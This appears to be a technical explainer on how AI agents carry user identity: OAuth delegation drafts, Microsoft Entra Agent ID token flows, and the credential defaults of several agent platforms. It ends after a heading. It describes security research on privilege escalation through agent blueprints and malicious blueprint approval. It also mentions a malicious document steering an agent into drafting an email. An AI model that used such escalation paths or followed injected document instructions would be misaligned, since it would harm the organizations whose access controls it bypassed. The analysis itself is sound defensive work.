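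South models the first step on the proposal *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users*, which produces an access token that identifies the user as the subject and the agent in either the act claim or an authorized-party field. Dana's token from the support portal identifies the triage agent as its audience and as eligible to act for Dana, but not yet as acting. Under the proposal, the token would already link the user to the agent before any exchange between agents.

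Older systems can't read such tokens. South suggests a gateway that accepts a token with both identities and replaces it with the API key the old system requires. The gateway can check Dana's permissions and log both parties, but the old system receives only the shared key. If the records database worked this way, the company would have to reproduce Dana's access rules in the gateway, and any program that reached the database by another route would bypass them.

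Agents that operate a web browser fit OAuth less well because they click through pages in the user's session and never request a token. South considers their actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's. South also acknowledges that the delegation records that make agents accountable can be used to track people across services. RFC 8693 recommends including only the minimum necessary data in tokens, which can mean replacing the user's name with a pseudonym.

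### When the next service belongs to another company

Suppose the records agent needs the warranty on Dana's laptop from the supplier, which runs its own authorization server. Her company's server can't issue a token that the supplier's systems will accept, and the supplier's server has no record of Dana. This problem predates AI agents, but Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) says agents have made it more common and more urgent.

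Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a general solution that combines token exchange with an older OAuth method for presenting a signed grant. The two authorization servers first need a trust relationship, which usually means that the supplier's server has the company's public key and accepts grants signed with the matching private key. The process then has six steps:

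1. The records agent finds the supplier's authorization server.
2. It sends the token it holds for Dana to its own company's server and asks for a grant addressed to the supplier's server.
3. The company's server checks the request and returns a signed grant, which lasts 60 seconds in the draft's example.
4. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's server.
5. The supplier's server verifies the grant and issues its own access token.
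6. The agent uses that token to call the warranty service.

The supplier's server must refuse the request if it can't identify the subject. Dana may have a different username there, so either server can translate her username. In the draft's example, johndoe at one company becomes doe.john at the other. The company's server can also remove information that the supplier doesn't need. For example, a bank might send a payment company the customer's transaction limit but leave out their premium status.

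Unlike RFC 8693, this draft states that an authorization server needs to check that the requested scope is no more privileged than the original token's. It also recommends addressing each grant to only one server, so the supplier can't present it to a third company. It advises the supplier's server not to issue refresh tokens, because the agent could keep using one after Dana had logged out of her own company.

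However, Schwenkschuster and colleagues don't define a format for the translated information, so the two companies have to agree on one and on what each field means. Dana's identity has to reach the supplier in a form it recognizes, but the draft treats the list of services the request has passed through as optional.

This work is the closest of the cross-domain efforts to becoming a standard. The IETF's steering group approved it in the summer of 2026, and in late August version 17 was waiting for an editor before publication. The IETF's approval notice refers to many existing implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source identity server.

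### Identity assertion grants

A company can take a shorter route if its employees already sign in to both applications through its identity provider, the system that holds their work accounts. The provider can issue an identity assertion, a signed statement that a person has signed in. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), often shortened to ID-JAG, describes how one application can use the assertion to get access to another.

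Suppose the support portal and a separate personnel application both use the company's identity provider. Dana signs in to the portal, which receives an identity assertion for her. The portal sends the assertion back to the provider and requests a grant addressed to the personnel application's authorization server. If company policy allows the connection, the provider issues the grant, and the portal exchanges it for an access token. The two applications don't need a new trust relationship with each other, because the personnel application's server already trusts the provider for logins.

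Okta, a large identity provider, sells this mechanism as Cross App Access. MCP has adopted it as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which has been stable since June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic has added it to several Claude products, and Microsoft's VS Code editor also supports it.

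The extension changes who gives consent. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each employee in an ordinary deployment approves each program's access to each MCP server. With the extension, an administrator sets the policy once for the whole company. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) describes the aim as letting users sign in once and reach every approved server without further prompts. As a result, people approve fewer prompts without reading them, and the company can cut off a program centrally. But Dana's login then shows only that she signed in, not that she asked an agent to change a record or knew an agent would be acting for her.

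These products are well ahead of the standard. The draft was at version 04 in May 2026, and the IETF working group was still developing it and had not submitted it to the steering group. Parecki (2026), announcing that version, wrote that it included feedback from companies building the mechanism, particularly those whose logins use SAML, an older standard.

A further hop is harder because the application that received the access token has no fresh login from Dana to present to the identity provider. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries evidence of the delegation so far. An authorization server could use it to issue the next grant without asking Dana to sign in again. The token would mainly be used between online applications that share an identity provider. As of June 2026, this was one person's proposal,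 and the IETF's working group had not adopted it.

### Transaction tokens inside one domain

Once the supplier's warranty service accepts a request, it may pass the work through several internal services, which also need to know whom the request concerns. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) covers calls within a single trust domain. When a request arrives, a service exchanges the incoming access token for a short-lived, signed transaction token. This token identifies the user and the software that made the request, and contains the context of the authorization. Each internal service passes the token on with its next call.

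Several services receive the same transaction token, as in the forwarding that MCP forbids, but this token is meant for the whole trust domain and for a single transaction. A service outside the domain should reject it. An attacker who steals Dana's ordinary access token from an internal service can use it from outside until it expires. Replacing the access token with a transaction token at the domain's entrance keeps it away from the internal services.

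The draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues had reached version 11 by the end of July 2026. The working group had agreed on the text and planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension for chains of agents, in which each handover between agents produces a new transaction token while the sub and act fields stay the same. That proposal also had no working group backing as of May.

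A request from Dana could pass through several of these mechanisms. Her company might use token exchange between its own agents and a signed grant to reach the supplier. The supplier might then create a transaction token for its internal services. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the actor across grants, access tokens and transaction tokens. Unless the two companies agree on one, the supplier may know that the request is for Dana but not which agent is acting for her.

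## How does Microsoft Entra let an agent act for a user?

Microsoft Entra ID, the identity service behind Microsoft 365, signs employees in and issues the tokens their applications use. Its extension for AI agents, Entra Agent ID, became generally available on May 1, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. Entra Agent ID lets an agent exchange a user's token for one that identifies both the user and the agent, as in RFC 8693, but with Microsoft's own request format and claims.

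In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for monitoring and managing agents. The number doesn't show how often agents act for signed-in users, because Entra also lets agents act under their own permissions.

### Blueprints, agent identities and agent user accounts

Entra normally represents an application with a service principal, an account that holds the application's permissions. For agents, it keeps credentials and permissions in separate objects:

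| Object | What it does | In Dana's company |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Holds the credentials and shared settings for one kind of agent | The template for the triage agent |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint inside one company and receives permissions that its agents there can inherit | The template's entry in the company's directory |
| Agent identity | Represents one agent and holds its permissions, but has no credentials | The triage agent |
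| Agent user account (optional) | Gives one agent a user account, for systems that accept only users | None |

In an example from Microsoft, a company deploys a sales assistant to several sales teams and gives each deployment its own agent identity. These identities all come from one blueprint, so an administrator can revoke a permission for every sales assistant at once, or disable them all. An agent identity can also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it.

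Each agent identity belongs to one blueprint and works in one tenant, which is a single organization's section of Entra. A blueprint can serve several tenants, so a software company can publish one to its customers. Each customer then gets its own blueprint principal and agent identities.

### The on-behalf-of flow, token by token

Suppose Dana uses the support portal to ask the triage agent for a summary of her ticket. Under the protocol in Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the agent gets a token for the ticket service in four steps:

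1. Dana signs in to the portal. Entra gives the portal an access token, Tc, which identifies Dana and has the triage agent's blueprint as its audience. The portal sends Tc to the agent's software along with her request.
2. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and asks to act as the triage agent. Entra returns an exchange token, T1.
3. The software makes another request to Entra, now under the triage agent's ID. It includes T1 to prove that the triage agent is calling, Tc to show whom the agent is acting for, and the permission it needs at the ticket service.
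4. Entra validates both tokens and returns a resource token, which the agent presents to the ticket service.

The portal handles the interactive sign-in because neither a blueprint nor an agent identity can start one. Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* explains that the agent's software must validate the Tc it receives before acting for Dana.

In step 2, Entra checks the blueprint's credential. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* says that a blueprint can act only as its own agents. The credential can be a secret, a certificate or a token from a managed identity, which is an account whose credentials Microsoft's cloud stores and replaces automatically. Microsoft prefers managed identities and warns against using secrets in production.

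In step 4, Entra checks that Tc's audience is the blueprint. If the portal sent a token for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data, Entra would reject it. Entra also checks that the blueprint obtained T1 and that T1's subject is the agent making the exchange.

Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about T1's audience. Some list the blueprint, while the on-behalf-of page lists Entra's token-exchange service. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas ran the flows for the security company Semperis and decoded the tokens. They found the token-exchange service in the audience field and the blueprint in the field for the application that had requested T1.

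Microsoft's on-behalf-of protocol normally lets a program exchange a token only if that program is the token's audience. An exception for agents lets the triage agent exchange Dana's token, Tc, even though its audience is the blueprint. The agent's software therefore determines which of the blueprint's agents will act for Dana, and it does so when it requests T1. In the sales example, either the North American or the South American agent could exchange the same user's token, even if the two had different permissions. By contrast, the may_act field in RFC 8693 can name a particular agent.

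### How the resource token identifies Dana and the agent

With readable names in place of Entra's long identifiers, the resource token's main fields would be:

```json
{
  "aud": "ticket-service",
  "idtyp": "user",
  "oid": "dana",
  "azp": "triage-agent",
  "scp": "tickets.read",
  "xms_act_fct": "11",
  "xms_par_app_azp": "triage-blueprint"
}
```

The oid claim identifies Dana, and idtyp shows that the subject is a user account. The azp claim, which some tokens call appid, identifies the triage agent. Because azp can also identify an ordinary application, Entra adds the xms_act_fct claim, where the value 11 marks the actor as an agent identity. The scp claim lists what the agent may do for Dana.

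The last claim identifies the blueprint. Microsoft recommends that services log this claim but not use it for access decisions, because a rule that admits a blueprint would admit every agent made from it.

The ticket service can identify both Dana and the agent, so this is delegation. Microsoft's documentation also uses "impersonation" when describing the flow, but it means the blueprint obtaining tokens as one of its agents.

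For a single hop, the token identifies the same two parties to the ticket service as a token with an act claim would. The formats differ once there is a second hop. Suppose the triage agent uses this flow to call the records agent, which then uses it to reach the records database. In the final token, azp would identify the records agent and xms_par_app_azp would identify that agent's blueprint. Microsoft documents no claim that identifies earlier agents, whereas a nested act claim would still identify the triage agent.

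Entra does carry forward some information about the subject, such as whether it is an agent's user account. But to learn that the triage agent was involved, an investigator would have to match separate log entries. This gap matters more for auditing than for access decisions, because under RFC 8693 the database is supposed to ignore earlier actors anyway.

The `xms` claims are also specific to Microsoft, so a service that looks only for the `act` claim won't identify the agent. A service that already accepts Entra tokens from ordinary applications can apply Dana's permissions as before, but it will treat the agent as another application unless someone programs it to read the `xms` claims.

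Before Entra issues a token, it applies the company's Conditional Access policies, which block or restrict access based on factors such as risk and location. In the on-behalf-of flow, Entra evaluates the policies that apply to Dana, because she is the token's subject. A policy that targets the triage agent has no effect, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an online tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation. An administrator who blocked the agent with such a policy would stop it from working under its own permissions but not from working for Dana. Disabling the blueprint would stop both, since Microsoft states that none of the blueprint's agents can then authenticate.

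### Tokens that don't identify a requesting user

In the autonomous flow, the agent's software obtains T1 in the same way and exchanges it without a user's token. The resource token identifies the triage agent as both subject and actor, and its roles claim lists the permissions an administrator has granted the agent. This flow would suit the overnight ticket sorting, which no user requests.

The agent-user flow is for systems that require a user account. In Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol*, the software exchanges T1 for another token, T2, then sends Entra both tokens and the username of the agent's own account. Entra returns a resource token with that account as its subject. The account has no password, and only one agent identity can use it.

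| Flow | Subject (oid) | Account type (idtyp) | Actor (azp) | Whose permissions reach the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of | Dana | User | Triage agent | Dana's, within the agent's delegated permissions |
| Autonomous | Triage agent | Application | Triage agent | The triage agent's |
| Agent user | The agent's user account | User | Triage agent | The account's, within the agent's delegated permissions |

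A service could easily misread the agent-user token, because its idtyp claim is "user" although no person is involved. To tell the difference, the service has to check a separate claim, xms_sub_fct, which contains the value 13 when the subject is an agent's user account. In Conditional Access, by contrast, a policy for all users doesn't cover agent user accounts, so an administrator has to select agents separately.

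If the triage agent answered Dana through the agent-user flow, the ticket service would receive nothing that identifies her, just as with a service account. The logs would be better, though, because each agent user account belongs to one agent, so they would show which agent acted.

All three flows start with the blueprint's credential, and one agent identity can hold both delegated permissions and its own. A developer could therefore answer Dana's request through the autonomous flow and still get a valid token from Entra, so the company's choice of flow, not Entra, determines whether her permissions apply.

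### Who consents to the agent's access

Before Entra puts a delegated permission in scp, someone has to consent to it. With an ordinary application, Dana could see a page listing the requested permissions and approve them herself. An agent identity gets an error if it tries to show her that page, so an administrator has to approve the permissions in advance through Microsoft's inheritable permissions mechanism.

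Before agents can inherit a permission from their blueprint, the developer must list the service it belongs to, such as Microsoft Graph, among those whose permissions the agents can inherit. An administrator must then grant the permission to the blueprint principal. From then on, Entra adds the permission to the tokens of every agent made from that blueprint in the tenant, including agents created later.

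Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* describes inheritance as all or nothing for each service, except that developers can set delegated permissions and an agent's own permissions separately. If an administrator later grants the blueprint principal another Graph permission of an inheritable type, all the blueprint's agents receive it. However, *Manage agent identities in your organization* recommends starting with a short list of individual permissions, an option the configuration page doesn't offer. The two pages also give different limits for the number of services a blueprint can list, 50 and 10.

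Developers can leave a sensitive service off the inheritable list. In one of Microsoft's examples, the developer of an agent for privileged operations does this so that an administrator must decide separately for each installation.

Microsoft's documentation on consent changed during 2026. In June, its guide to interactive agents described sending users a link, for example in a chat message, to approve an agent's permissions. By September, the on-behalf-of page ruled this out and told developers to use inheritable permissions. The same page still states near the top that the flow requires users' consent to access their data.

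Dana may still see a consent page when the portal first connects to the agent, as Vasilevitzky and Elkabas did with their test application. That page covers the portal's access to the agent, not the agent's access to her tickets. When the agent acts "on behalf of" Dana, Entra has evidence that she signed in and that an administrator approved the permissions, but no evidence that she agreed to them herself.

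There is a reasonable case for moving consent to administrators, as the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension to MCP also does, because the company is responsible for most of the data. But one administrator's approval can cover every user and every future agent of that kind, so a mistake can affect more people than one employee's mistake would.

The administrator may not see every permission at first either, because the initial review shows only those that the developer declared on the blueprint. The developer can ask for others later, and agents can inherit those too once an administrator approves them. According to Microsoft's documentation, inherited permissions appear only in the agent identity's tokens, not on the agent identity in the admin center or through Graph. Semperis found that a beta version of Graph has since added fields that list them.

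A person can grant consent without having full control of the tenant. Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* announced in March 2026 that AI Administrators could consent for the whole tenant, except to permissions that let an application use Graph under its own authority. In September, *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID* (Asböck, 2026) reported that Microsoft had added a privileged permission to the role that allows consent to delegated permissions.

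### Compass Security's tests

Microsoft says it prevents agents from holding certain high-risk Graph permissions, including one to manage all of a tenant's applications. In June 2026, the security firm Compass Security reported on about two weeks of research into these limits and into who can control an agent.

Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, or about 91%. The percentage is a poor measure of risk, since permissions differ greatly in power and somebody still has to grant them. Six of the allowed permissions are more worrying. They let an agent use Graph under its own authority, and Compass classifies them as dangerous. One lets an agent update other applications and add credentials to them, so it has much of the effect of the blocked permission to manage applications. Another lets an agent assign administrator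 roles.

Agents can also be given privileges outside Graph. Entra blocked attempts to make an agent a Global Administrator, the role with full control of a tenant, but Compass found no such restrictions on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where an agent could be an owner of resources.

In roughly 460 further tests, Compass examined who could change blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities. It used six administrator roles, the owner and sponsor roles, and 24 Graph permissions to try actions such as adding a credential, an owner or a permission. Only 60 tests succeeded. Administrators of ordinary applications couldn't control the agent objects, and sponsors could only add more sponsors.

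The low success rate is reassuring about most roles, but Agent ID Administrators, AI Administrators and a blueprint's owners could all perform every tested action on the blueprint, including adding credentials. AI Administrators can also consent to delegated permissions, so one person may be able to decide what a kind of agent can do and then obtain credentials to act as it.

Anyone who controls a blueprint also controls its agents, because the agents have no credentials of their own. Whoever presents a valid credential for the blueprint can get T1 from Entra for any of its agents. A person who adds a credential to the blueprint can therefore act as any of those agents, with that agent's permissions. In Compass's demonstration, an attacker took over a blueprint owner's account and made it a Global Administrator by using an agent that could assign roles.

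The on-behalf-of flow gives users some protection here, because the attacker would also need a token from Dana to act for her. The autonomous and agent-user flows need no token from a person, so the attacker could use them to get the agents' own permissions and access to the agents' user accounts. Compass recommends giving agents delegated permissions instead of their own wherever possible.

The demonstration depended on someone having already given the agent a dangerous permission, and Compass didn't measure how many companies do that. Compass also left Conditional Access out of its tests and warned that Microsoft was changing the system quickly.

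### Microsoft's changes in November 2026

Compass had found that every blueprint principal could create new agents, even when that permission was not visible. This made blueprints from other companies particularly risky, because the publisher keeps the credentials. In one demonstration, an administrator approved an attacker's blueprint. The attacker then created an agent in the victim's tenant, and the agent inherited the approved permissions.

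Microsoft has since stopped automatically granting the right to create agents. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026) reported that administrators would have to grant it explicitly from November 4, with the rollout due to finish later that month. An attacker who tricks an administrator into approving a blueprint would now need approval for that permission too. The change doesn't affect an attacker who controls a blueprint that already has agents. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026), written on November 5, still described the blueprint as holding all its agents' credentials.

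Two days later, another security company, Proofpoint, published *BluePhishing* (2026), which also examined attacks that persuade a company to approve an outside blueprint. It concluded that Entra Agent ID closely resembles Microsoft's older model for applications and can be abused in many of the same ways.

Another change that took effect on November 4 lets any user create a blueprint unless an administrator turns the setting off. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, welcomed the setting but called it "absolutely not OK" to enable it by default. *Entra ID Agent Blueprint* (Carius) reports that a user in one tenant created an agent on October 28, a week before the announced date.

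A blueprint's agents can't access company data until an administrator grants them permissions. But suppose Dana creates and owns a blueprint, and Omar later approves broad permissions for its agents to use by themselves. Dana could then add a credential and act as an agent with more authority than she has.

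## Which identity do agent platforms use by default?

Entra can issue a token that identifies both Dana and the agent working for her, but the agent's software has to request it. Whether it does depends on the platform and how the agent is set up. ServiceNow's agents run as the initiating user by default. The platforms below mostly leave the decision to a builder or developer, and many of the options omit the user's identity.

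### Copilot Studio and the builder's login

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming. Its agents reach other services through automated workflows and connectors, which are ready-made links to products such as SharePoint. When a builder adds a tool that needs a login, they can choose whether it uses the builder's credentials or those of whoever is using the agent.

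If the company's records agent uses Dana's credentials, she signs in when it first needs the records database, or it reuses a session she already has. If it uses a login that Omar stored when he built it, his permissions apply to her request. Microsoft calls such logins "maker-provided credentials" and warns about this risk.

Microsoft says most Copilot Studio connectors act with the user's permissions. But by default, builders can choose whether an agent uses the user's credentials or their own. With the builder's credentials, colleagues don't have to log in, and the agent can work when no user is present.

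*Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a guide for builders, explains that an agent triggered by an incoming email can't ask anyone to sign in. It recommends that all such agents use the builder's credentials, and that builders treat those credentials like a service account with minimal privileges. That is difficult with a login like Omar's, which can change records even if the agent only needs to sort tickets.

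Companies have another incentive to use a shared identity when they want several people to use the same agent. *Works on My Agent, the New "Works on My Computer"* (Gomez, 2026) relays Microsoft's warning that agents are hard to share when their outside connections depend on each user's identity. A company can give the agent a service principal, set up one connection for everyone, or have each user sign in. The first two options replace the user's identity with a shared one.

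Security teams can at least look for stored logins. *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, a search query for Microsoft's security-monitoring product Sentinel, finds agents whose MCP tools use the builder's credentials and recommends managed identities instead. Managed identities would remove Omar's personal permissions from the agent, but the request to the database still wouldn't identify Dana as the person asking.

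### The setting that blocks builder's credentials

An administrator can block the use of builders' credentials in an environment (a separately managed space for agents and data) or a group of environments. The block covers connectors, built-in actions and workflows, and also prevents agents from using stored API keys. The block is off by default, according to Microsoft's release plan.

The release date has moved several times. Microsoft first planned a preview for early August 2025 and general availability for that fall, according to a notice reposted by the IT company itelio. Later notices gave September 19 and then October 30, 2025. Microsoft says the preview opened on September 3, 2025, and it moved general availability to August 2026. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), a roadmap entry from July, still listed the feature as in development.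 The most recent notice that itelio reposted gives the date as August 25, 2026.

That date has passed, and Microsoft's instructions describe a setting that administrators can use, without calling it a preview. The instructions are undated and don't include when general availability began, so they don't confirm that Microsoft met its August date. During the delays, administrators could use the preview to block these credentials.

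Turning on the block immediately switches every tool in every affected agent to the user's credentials, and people who start new conversations may have to sign in. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in. The block will therefore stop the company's overnight ticket sorting if it relies on Omar's login.

Because the setting applies to whole environments, the company could move the overnight agent to an environment that still allows the builder's credentials. It could then enforce the user's identity for the agents that employees talk to. The overnight agent would keep running with Omar's permissions, so the company would also need to limit who can use or change it.

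Microsoft has also planned a narrower control. Its *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a check that would stop builders from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, such as the builder's own login. Builders could still use their own logins while developing an agent. As of July 2026, Microsoft planned to release a preview that month and make the check generally available in September.

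Agent accounts could replace the builder's login for background work. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced them for Copilot Studio in October, describing agents that belong to the organization and remain when employees leave. Such an agent would keep working after Omar left, but its account wouldn't identify Dana to the receiving service. In *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, Microsoft tells administrators to distinguish these accounts from agents acting on behalf of users, because the two differ in how they use access and how that access is governed.

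An agent can also have its own identity without using it for tool calls. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that every new Copilot Studio agent now gets an Entra identity, and that administrators can't opt out. Microsoft's pages give different start dates for this, May and July 2026. The records agent could have an entry in the company's directory and still call the database with Omar's login.

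### When one Copilot Studio agent calls another

Gomez built a demonstration in which one agent takes orders and passes work to three specialist agents, for sales, finance and inventory. The first agent has no tools. The specialists share an MCP server with eight tools. The sales agent may use four of them, and the finance and inventory agents may use two each.

Gomez exported the agents' definitions and found that every call to the MCP server runs in a mode called "Invoker," under the signed-in user's connection. So in this setup, calling another agent doesn't switch to the builder's login. The evidence comes from the configuration, though, and Gomez notes that nobody has yet run the whole chain as a second user.

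Sharing an agent doesn't share the agents it calls, so if Dana's company gives her the triage agent but not the records agent, her request can fail at the first hop. A workflow between the two can also fail if it uses her connection and she has no access to its environment. These failures protect the called agent, but they also make a single shared login more attractive to someone trying to get a chain working.

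The platform also can't make the receiving service check an identity. In *Scoped for the Agent, Open to the URL*, Gomez looked for the code that enforced the three specialists' different permissions and found that the custom MCP server had no authentication, so it couldn't distinguish one specialist from another or identify the user. Copilot Studio limited which tools each specialist could call, whatever the model's output, but the server would not have rejected a call that broke those limits.

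That was a flaw in one demonstration server, not a default of Copilot Studio, but it shows why an "Invoker" setting isn't enough evidence that the user's permissions apply. Microsoft also lets builders decide when an agent should call another agent that has more authority, and the platform won't stop them from connecting the two.

### Foundry's five connection types

Microsoft Foundry is a platform for developers who write and host their own agents. Its toolboxes collect several tools behind one address, so the agent's code doesn't have to manage their logins. Whoever connects a tool chooses one of five types of authentication, as Microsoft's *Building Agents that Act on Your Behalf with Toolboxes in Foundry* (2026) explains:

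| Connection type | Whose identity reaches the tool | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| `agentic-identity` | The agent's | Calls between services, with an audit record for each agent |
| `project-managed-identity` | The Foundry project's | Calls between services that don't need to know the user |
| `oauth2` | The user's | Tools whose answers depend on the user |
| `custom-keys` | The stored API key's | Outside services that accept keys |
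| `none` | Nobody's | Public services |

If the records agent reached the database through one of these connections, only `oauth2` would let the database apply Dana's permissions. The developer has to supply the addresses of the authorization and token services, a client ID, a client secret and a list of scopes, and each user has to consent. Foundry then obtains and refreshes the tokens.

Microsoft argues that developers who build this themselves instead of using toolboxes can spend weeks on it and still make dangerous mistakes. For example, a program normally stores users' tokens temporarily so that it doesn't have to request a new one for every call. If it files Omar's token under the wrong label, it could use his access for Dana's request without any warning. Foundry stores each user's tokens separately. Microsoft gives no data on how often developers make this mistake, but a shared identity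 avoids the risk because there are no individual users' tokens to mix up.

An agent may even share its own identity with other agents. Microsoft gives all unpublished agents in a Foundry project a common identity, and an agent gets a separate one when its developer publishes it. Permissions don't transfer to the new identity. Microsoft's deployment tool automatically gives the shared identity a basic role, but developers must assign each published agent's roles themselves.

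Sharing one set of permissions among all the agents in a project makes early testing easier. It also lets an agent under test use permissions granted for another agent. Microsoft advises publishing an agent if it needs tighter limits or its own audit trail.

### A2A calls from Foundry

Foundry offers similar choices when one agent calls another over A2A. The calling agent can use a stored key, its own identity, the project's identity, OAuth identity passthrough or no authentication. Microsoft states that only OAuth identity passthrough preserves the user's context.

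With passthrough, Dana gets a consent link the first time she uses the triage agent. She signs in to the service behind the records agent and authorizes the triage agent to access her data there. Foundry stores an access token and a refresh token for that combination of user and agent. When the triage agent calls the records agent, Foundry attaches Dana's access token and renews it when necessary.

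The access token usually lasts about an hour, while the refresh token may last for weeks or until someone revokes it. To use passthrough, Dana also needs a role in the Foundry project and permission in the service itself. With a shared identity, she doesn't need to go through the consent step or have her own permissions in that service.

Microsoft recommends the shared methods when all users should have the same access, such as to one collection of company information. Stored keys are the least secure of these methods, because anyone with access to the Foundry project can read the secrets in its connections. A developer who isn't allowed to change personnel records could therefore obtain a key that permits it and use that key outside the agent.

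Passthrough also covers only the connection from the triage agent to the records agent. The records agent still has to obtain a suitable token for the database, or its call to the database will not carry Dana's identity.

### An agent that lost the user's token after publication

Even when a developer chooses the user's identity, it may not arrive through every chat application. *OAuth Identity Passthrough Not Supported for Foundry Agents Published to M365 Copilot* (Coronado, 2026), a March post on Microsoft's support forum, describes an agent that called an MCP server with per-user permissions. In Foundry's testing area, the server received the user's token and the agent worked. After Coronado published the agent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the server received only the project's managed identity and the request failed.

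A moderator from Microsoft explained that Foundry's testing area and Copilot use different protocols to reach the agent. The testing area uses the Responses API, which supports passing on the user's authority. Copilot uses the Activity protocol, which didn't forward the user's OAuth token, so Foundry used the project's identity for the tool call. The same limit applied to Teams and other channels built on Microsoft's Bot Framework.

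Coronado noticed the problem because the server didn't work without a user. If the server had accepted the project's identity, the published agent would have seemed to work, but everyone's requests would have run with the project's permissions.

The moderator suggested several workarounds. The agent could include the user's ID or email address in its request, but the server would need a way to verify it. A company could also build its own token exchange, or place a service between Copilot and the MCP server that identifies the user and attaches a token. For strict enforcement of each user's permissions, the moderator recommended staying with the Responses API.

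Microsoft gave no date for a fix. In its July announcement of toolboxes, Microsoft promises to keep each caller's tokens separate but doesn't mention agents published to Copilot or Teams. The announcement therefore leaves unclear whether the missing token now reaches the tool, so a company would have to test its agent in the application its employees use.

### MuleSoft, Google and Databricks

MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration product, sets the identity for a call in a gateway rather than in the agent's code. After the agent has chosen where to send a call, the gateway intercepts it and replaces the credential according to the policy for that route. Of the three policies Salesforce describes, one performs a token exchange using either RFC 8693 or Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow, and another uses the calling agent's own credentials and leaves out the user.

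The third policy is for services that don't accept the company's logins, such as an employee's or customer's own bank. When the agent tries to make a transfer, the gateway returns a request for authorization. The application shows the bank's login page in the conversation, and the user signs in there. The application then puts the bank's token in its next A2A message, and the gateway moves the token into the request's authorization header and deletes it from the message.

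The same agent can therefore use the user's identity for one service and its own for another without changes to its code. But whoever configures the gateway must classify each route correctly, and MuleSoft's policies don't protect calls that bypass the gateway.

On Google's cloud, Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, makes a separate decision for each of the four MCP servers that an agent uses. Stevens works for the consultancy Sakura Sky, and the result is a design for one deployment, not a description of Google's defaults:

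- The document server receives an on-behalf-of token for the employee, so search results should contain only what that employee could read directly.
- The email server receives a token for the employee who approved the message. The agent only proposes the email, and a separate backend program sends it after approval.
- BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, receives the agent's own identity, because the agent reads a fixed set of tables.
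- An outside ticketing service receives a token that the employee authorized. Google's Agent Identity auth manager stores it.

The email arrangement lets the user control an action as well as an identity. If a malicious document persuades the agent to write an email, the agent has no token to send it. But the employee still has to notice that something is wrong before approving the message. The backend also becomes a valuable target, because anyone who controls it can impersonate recently active employees on the company's servers.

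Stevens uses the agent's identity for BigQuery partly because the employees sign in through Microsoft Entra, and enforcing each Entra user's permissions on individual rows would require extra integration work. Using the agent's identity is a reasonable compromise for a fixed set of tables, provided that everyone who uses the agent is allowed to see any data it can return from them.

In November 2025, Databricks, a data and AI platform, offered on-behalf-of-user authorization in public preview. It was off by default until a workspace administrator enabled it. Databricks' *Deploy an agent using on-behalf-of-user authorization* explains how a developer then requests access as the person using the agent. The developer also lists the APIs the agent needs, and Databricks limits the user's token to those.

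In the sample code, an ordinary connection uses the agent's system credentials, and the developer must add a separate option to use the user's. The developer has to create the user's connection while handling that user's request, because the user isn't known when the agent starts. One agent can use both kinds of credentials, for example to reach a shared language model under its own authority and a sensitive search index under the user's.

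Calls to other agents can widen access again. A Databricks agent can be given permission to run a serving endpoint (the address of a deployed model or agent) on behalf of a user. Databricks warns that the endpoint may have access to interfaces that the calling agent isn't allowed to use. Limiting the calling agent's token therefore doesn't guarantee the same limits on the endpoint.

### The platforms compared

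| Platform | Identity for tool calls | Identity for calls to another agent | Who can require the user's identity | What the receiving service sees | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | The builder chooses; most connectors use the user's | The user's connection in Gomez's demonstration | An administrator, for an environment; off by default | The user, the builder or a shared account | Microsoft, undated; Gomez, November 6, 2026 |
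| Foundry | The developer chooses from five types | The developer chooses; only OAuth passthrough keeps the user | The developer, for each connection | The user, agent, project, key or nobody | Microsoft, July 22, 2026; Microsoft, undated |
| MuleSoft | The gateway's policy for the route | The gateway's policy for the route | Whoever configures the gateway | The user or the calling agent | Salesforce, undated |
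| Google, in Stevens's design | The developer chooses for each server | None; the design has one agent | The developer, for each server | The employee or the agent | Stevens, October 26, 2026 |
| Databricks | The agent's system credentials unless the developer adds the user's | The user's to run the endpoint, which may have wider access | An administrator enables it, then the developer uses it | The user or the agent's system credentials | Databricks, November 2025 |

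### Why shared identities are convenient

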